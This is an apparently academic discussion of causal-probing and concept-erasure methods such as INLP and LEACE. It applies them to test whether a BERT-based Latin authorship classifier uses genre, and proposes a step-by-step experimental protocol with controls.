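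*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to erase non-linear information as well, by projecting along the gradients of a non-linear probe. The LEACE paper conjectures that no method can erase a property against every possible non-linear reader without ruining the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. For the Latin classifier, the researcher can avoid most of this problem by erasing genre from the numbers that the output weights multiply, since no non-linear layer remains to recover it. The earlier four-author example is an exception, because with more than two labels the highest score can still reveal a property that no average score reveals.

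### How reliable the interventions are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well six interventions do what they are meant to. Two, INLP and RLACE, remove a property. The other four replace its value, for example by moving the vector of a singular subject until it looks plural. Moving text A from (2, 1) to (1, 2) in the earlier toy example was also a replacement.

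To judge the result they trained separate validation probes, on different data in which the properties were uncorrelated. For a property with two values, the scores are

completeness = 1 − 2·|p − ½| for removal, or p for replacement

reliability = 2·completeness·selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

For removal, p is the validation probe's probability for either value, and for replacement it is the probability of the new value. Selectivity is 1 when the validation probes for other properties give the same outputs before and after the intervention. An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but its reliability is 0 if the validation probe was certain beforehand. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

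The tests had BERT choose between verb forms such as "locks" and "lock". The correct form depends on the number of the subject, and the interventions were supposed to leave alone the number of another noun just before the verb. All the methods became less selective as they became more complete, and none was reliable at every layer. Non-linear methods did better in the early and middle layers, and linear ones did better in the later layers. Replacing a property was more complete and more reliable than removing it at every layer, and the more reliable interventions also changed BERT's answers more.

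I think part of the gap between removal and replacement comes from how they are scored. A replacement scores well if it pushes the vector far enough past the validation probe's boundary, whereas a removal has to land almost exactly on it. Still, to learn what the network does when a property changes, it is better to change the property than to remove it, because removal produces a kind of vector that never otherwise occurs in the network.

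Canby and colleagues also criticise the earlier objections, saying that previous studies showed only that someone could still fine-tune a model to use a supposedly removed property, when the question is what the model already does. This doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues very well, because their main experiments kept the classifier frozen. Canby and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that critics had used evidence about linear removal alone against interventions in general.

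*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to two other models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its main comparison is between a new method and three that replace a property's value, and includes no removal method. INLP is now mainly a baseline and the source of the basic idea. LEACE is better for linear removal, but Canby and colleagues did not test it, so it is unclear how it compares with replacement.

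### Erasing genre from the Latin classifier

Genre and authorship overlap so much in the Latin corpus that even a perfect linear eraser would give misleading results. In the earlier extreme case, each document vector holds five numbers, 1 for the true author and 0 for the others. The vector stays the same when an author switches genre, so the classifier cannot be using genre. But the average letter still differs from the average literary passage, because Pier della Vigna wrote two-thirds of the words in the letters.

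Applying the LEACE formula with the proportions from the word counts gives a passage by Pier the values 0.13 for Pier, 0.42 for Pietro Alighieri, 0.25 for Benvenuto, 0.21 for Boccaccio and just below zero for Dante. If the output layer picks the author with the highest value, it now assigns every letter by Pier to Pietro but still classifies the other four authors' passages correctly. Accuracy falls from 100 to 90.4 per cent, and someone running amnesic probing would wrongly report that the classifier uses genre. The random control would not expose the mistake, because removing a random direction among 768 barely changes these five values.

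The covariance that LEACE removes can be split into two parts. Let z be 1 for a letter and 0 otherwise, π_y the share of author y's passages that are letters, 1_y a marker for author y, and c_y the difference between that author's average letter vector and average literary vector. Then

Cov(h, z) = Σ_y π_y · Cov(h, 1_y) + Σ_y P(y) · π_y(1 − π_y) · c_y

The first sum contains only differences between authors. The second contains genre differences within an author's work, with terms only for Dante and Boccaccio, because π_y is 0 or 1 for everyone else. Ordinary LEACE erases their total. SPLINCE doesn't help in the extreme case where the second sum is zero, because the genre covariance is then a combination of the author covariances, and one cannot delete it while preserving all of them.

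The same thing happens outside toy cases. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove the writer's dialect, as a marker of race, from a classifier that labelled tweets happy or sad, and then refitted its last layer. When both dialects were equally common in both classes, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80 per cent of the sad ones in the other, it fell from 84 to 67 per cent. The Latin corpus is closer to the second situation. They also fitted each round's probe on examples from a single class, an early attempt to remove the property within classes.

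He and colleagues turned this idea into a formula, task-conditional LEACE, which removes only the within-label differences. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE, while the property stayed about as hard to read among patients with the same diagnosis as it was after ordinary LEACE. Their formula is for two labels, but the principle also applies to the Latin classifier. The researcher would erase at most two directions, c for Dante and c for Boccaccio, and keep the differences between authors.

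This also makes the result easier to interpret. If the classifier becomes less sure that Pier wrote his letters when the two directions are erased, then the classifier had been treating the letter form as evidence for Pier. The date is very unlikely to explain that, because Boccaccio's letters were written a century after Pier's. Editing remains a possible explanation, since Boccaccio's letters and literary works come from different editions.

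A matching control shuffles the genre labels among passages by the same author, then applies ordinary LEACE to the shuffled labels. The shuffle preserves the first sum in the formula and brings the second close to zero, so any extra damage from erasing with the real labels must come from genre differences within authors. In the example with five numbers, real and shuffled erasure do the same harm, so the comparison no longer gives a false positive.

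Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, shows how much such a placebo can matter. Internal measurements of small networks seemed to give a 16.1 per cent improvement in matching networks that would respond alike to a change in training. Truong then permuted the part of those measurements that simpler observables could not predict, and 30 per cent of the permuted runs did at least as well.

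### Changing the texts

Erasing genre requires knowing where the vector encodes it. Changing the text avoids this requirement, but nobody can turn a commentary into a letter and keep everything else fixed.

The most direct version trains a classifier on an author's letters and tests it on the same author's literary prose. This is possible only for Dante and Boccaccio. By the word counts, their letters would give about 128 training passages and their literary works about 1,130 test passages. A classifier that always answered "Boccaccio" would be right on 89 per cent of the test set, so the result has to be reported for each author separately. Because all the training passages are letters, genre cannot help the classifier tell the authors apart, much like tense in the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues. A classifier that does well has found habits that persist across genres, but the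 result does not show what a classifier does when genre is available as a cue.

A crossed design tests whether a classifier relies on genre or on the author's style. The researcher trains the classifier on Dante's treatises (about 123 passages) and Boccaccio's letters (about 104), then tests it on Dante's letters and Boccaccio's literary works. Genre identifies the author perfectly in training but points to the wrong author for every test passage. A classifier that relied on genre alone would therefore misclassify every test passage, while one that relied on style alone would do about as well as on new passages of the kind it had trained on.

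For comparison, the researcher retrains on a balanced set with equal numbers of letter and literary passages from each author, which leaves about 256 passages. The crossed and balanced training sets should be the same size, because in earlier work on authorship verifiers, smaller training sets explained much of an apparent genre effect.

These designs test the training recipe, with two authors in place of five. To stay closer to the published classifier, one can fine-tune it on everything except Boccaccio's letters and see whose name it gives them. If it relies on genre, the names should be Pier's or Dante's, the only letter-writers left. Kumar and colleagues offer a way to put a number on this, which they call the spuriousness score:

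ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

Here the minority consists of the texts that go against the usual pairing of label and property. Acc* is the accuracy on those texts of a clean classifier, meaning one trained on data in which the property never varies. For the Latin corpus, the minority would be the letters of Dante and Boccaccio, and the clean classifier would be trained only on letters. If the clean classifier got 95 per cent of new letters by these two writers right and the merged classifier got 76 per cent right, ψ would be 0.2.

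Finally, the researcher can edit the signs of genre and leave the rest of a passage unchanged. Letters suit this test because their conventions come mostly at the beginning. The researcher could cut the greeting and compare the classifier's probabilities before and after, or add a greeting to the start of a chapter of Boccaccio's mythology and see whether the prediction shifts towards Pier.

The main risk in deleting a greeting to test whether a classifier uses genre is that the greeting may also name the writer. The greeting of the *Epistle to Cangrande*, for example, includes the words "devotissimus suus Dantes Alagherii". If the classifier's output changes when such a greeting is deleted, it may be responding to the loss of the name rather than the genre. Names therefore need a neutral replacement before the greeting is deleted. Deleting an equal number of words from elsewhere in the passage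 controls for length.

Editing a text tests only the signs that the editor thought to change. If cutting the greetings from letters doesn't change the classifier's output, the classifier may still respond to forms of address or to imperial politics, a frequent subject of Pier's letters. Kumar and colleagues express the same reservation about training on edited examples, which they recommend as an alternative to erasure.

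The *Epistle* could serve as a further test, since its writer marks where the letter ends and the commentary begins ("formula consumata epistole", the formula of the letter being complete). If the label switched there, the classifier could be using genre, but the two parts could also have different writers, so this text alone can't settle which explanation is right.

### A protocol for the Latin classifier

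Truong quotes a useful requirement from earlier work on interventions, that researchers should predict the direction of the effect beforehand and compare the outcome with that prediction. The following protocol is one way to do that for the classifier of Setzu and colleagues.

1. Count the passages by author and genre, and divide them into two halves, one for fine-tuning and one for everything after it. Whole works go to one side where an author has several in a genre. Where there is only one, as with Pietro's commentary, each half gets a continuous stretch of it.
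2. Fine-tune the classifier on the first half several times with different random seeds, and freeze it.
3. On the second half, probe Boccaccio's passages alone for genre, fitting on some of his texts and testing on others.
4. Erase the within-author genre directions from the numbers that the output weights multiply. Separately, erase the real genre labels and the shuffled ones with ordinary LEACE. Fit each eraser on some of these passages and count changed author labels on the others, rotating the roles. LEACE has to estimate how 768 numbers vary together, which is why the second half needs to be so large (about 1,360 passages).
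5. Fine-tune again without Boccaccio's letters, then without Dante's, and record the names the classifier gives them.
6. Replace the names in the greetings, then compare cutting the greetings with cutting other words.
7. Run the frozen classifier on the 112 letters and 21 literary works in the two collections that are not by any of the five authors. It has to give a wrong name each time, and what matters is which one.

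| Test | If the vectors hold only authorship | If genre is decodable but unused | If the classifier uses genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Boccaccio alone | AUROC near 0.5 | well above 0.5 | well above 0.5 |
| Real against shuffled erasure | same number of changed labels | same number | more changes with the real labels |
| Boccaccio's letters withheld | mostly named Boccaccio | mostly named Boccaccio | mostly named Pier or Dante |
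| Greeting cut | no more effect than other cuts | no more effect | Pier's probability drops more |
| Texts by other writers | names depend little on genre | names depend little on genre | letters go mainly to Pier |

The probe separates the first hypothesis from the other two, but only the interventions and the text tests can separate those two from each other. If editing the greetings makes no difference and real erasure does, the classifier most likely uses features of letters that the editing missed.

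The test on withheld letters is the most open to dispute, because Boccaccio may write differently in letters, and a classifier that had learned only style could then fail to recognise him too. A second classifier, fine-tuned only on the literary works of the four authors who wrote any, can help. If it recognises Boccaccio in the same letters and the classifier also trained on Pier's letters does not, the genre of Pier's letters is the better explanation for the error, though including Pier also adds one more author to confuse with Boccaccio. The test on texts by other writers has a similar weakness, because letters resemble each other in more than genre, and their dates and editions differ from those of the literary works.

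All of this rests on few texts, and the sensible unit to count is the letter, not the passage. If the classifier attributed 20 of Boccaccio's 24 withheld letters to him, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from 64 to 93 per cent. That would rule out a classifier that relies mostly on genre, but not one that gives genre a modest weight. Ruling out the latter would require adding more writers who left both letters and literary prose.
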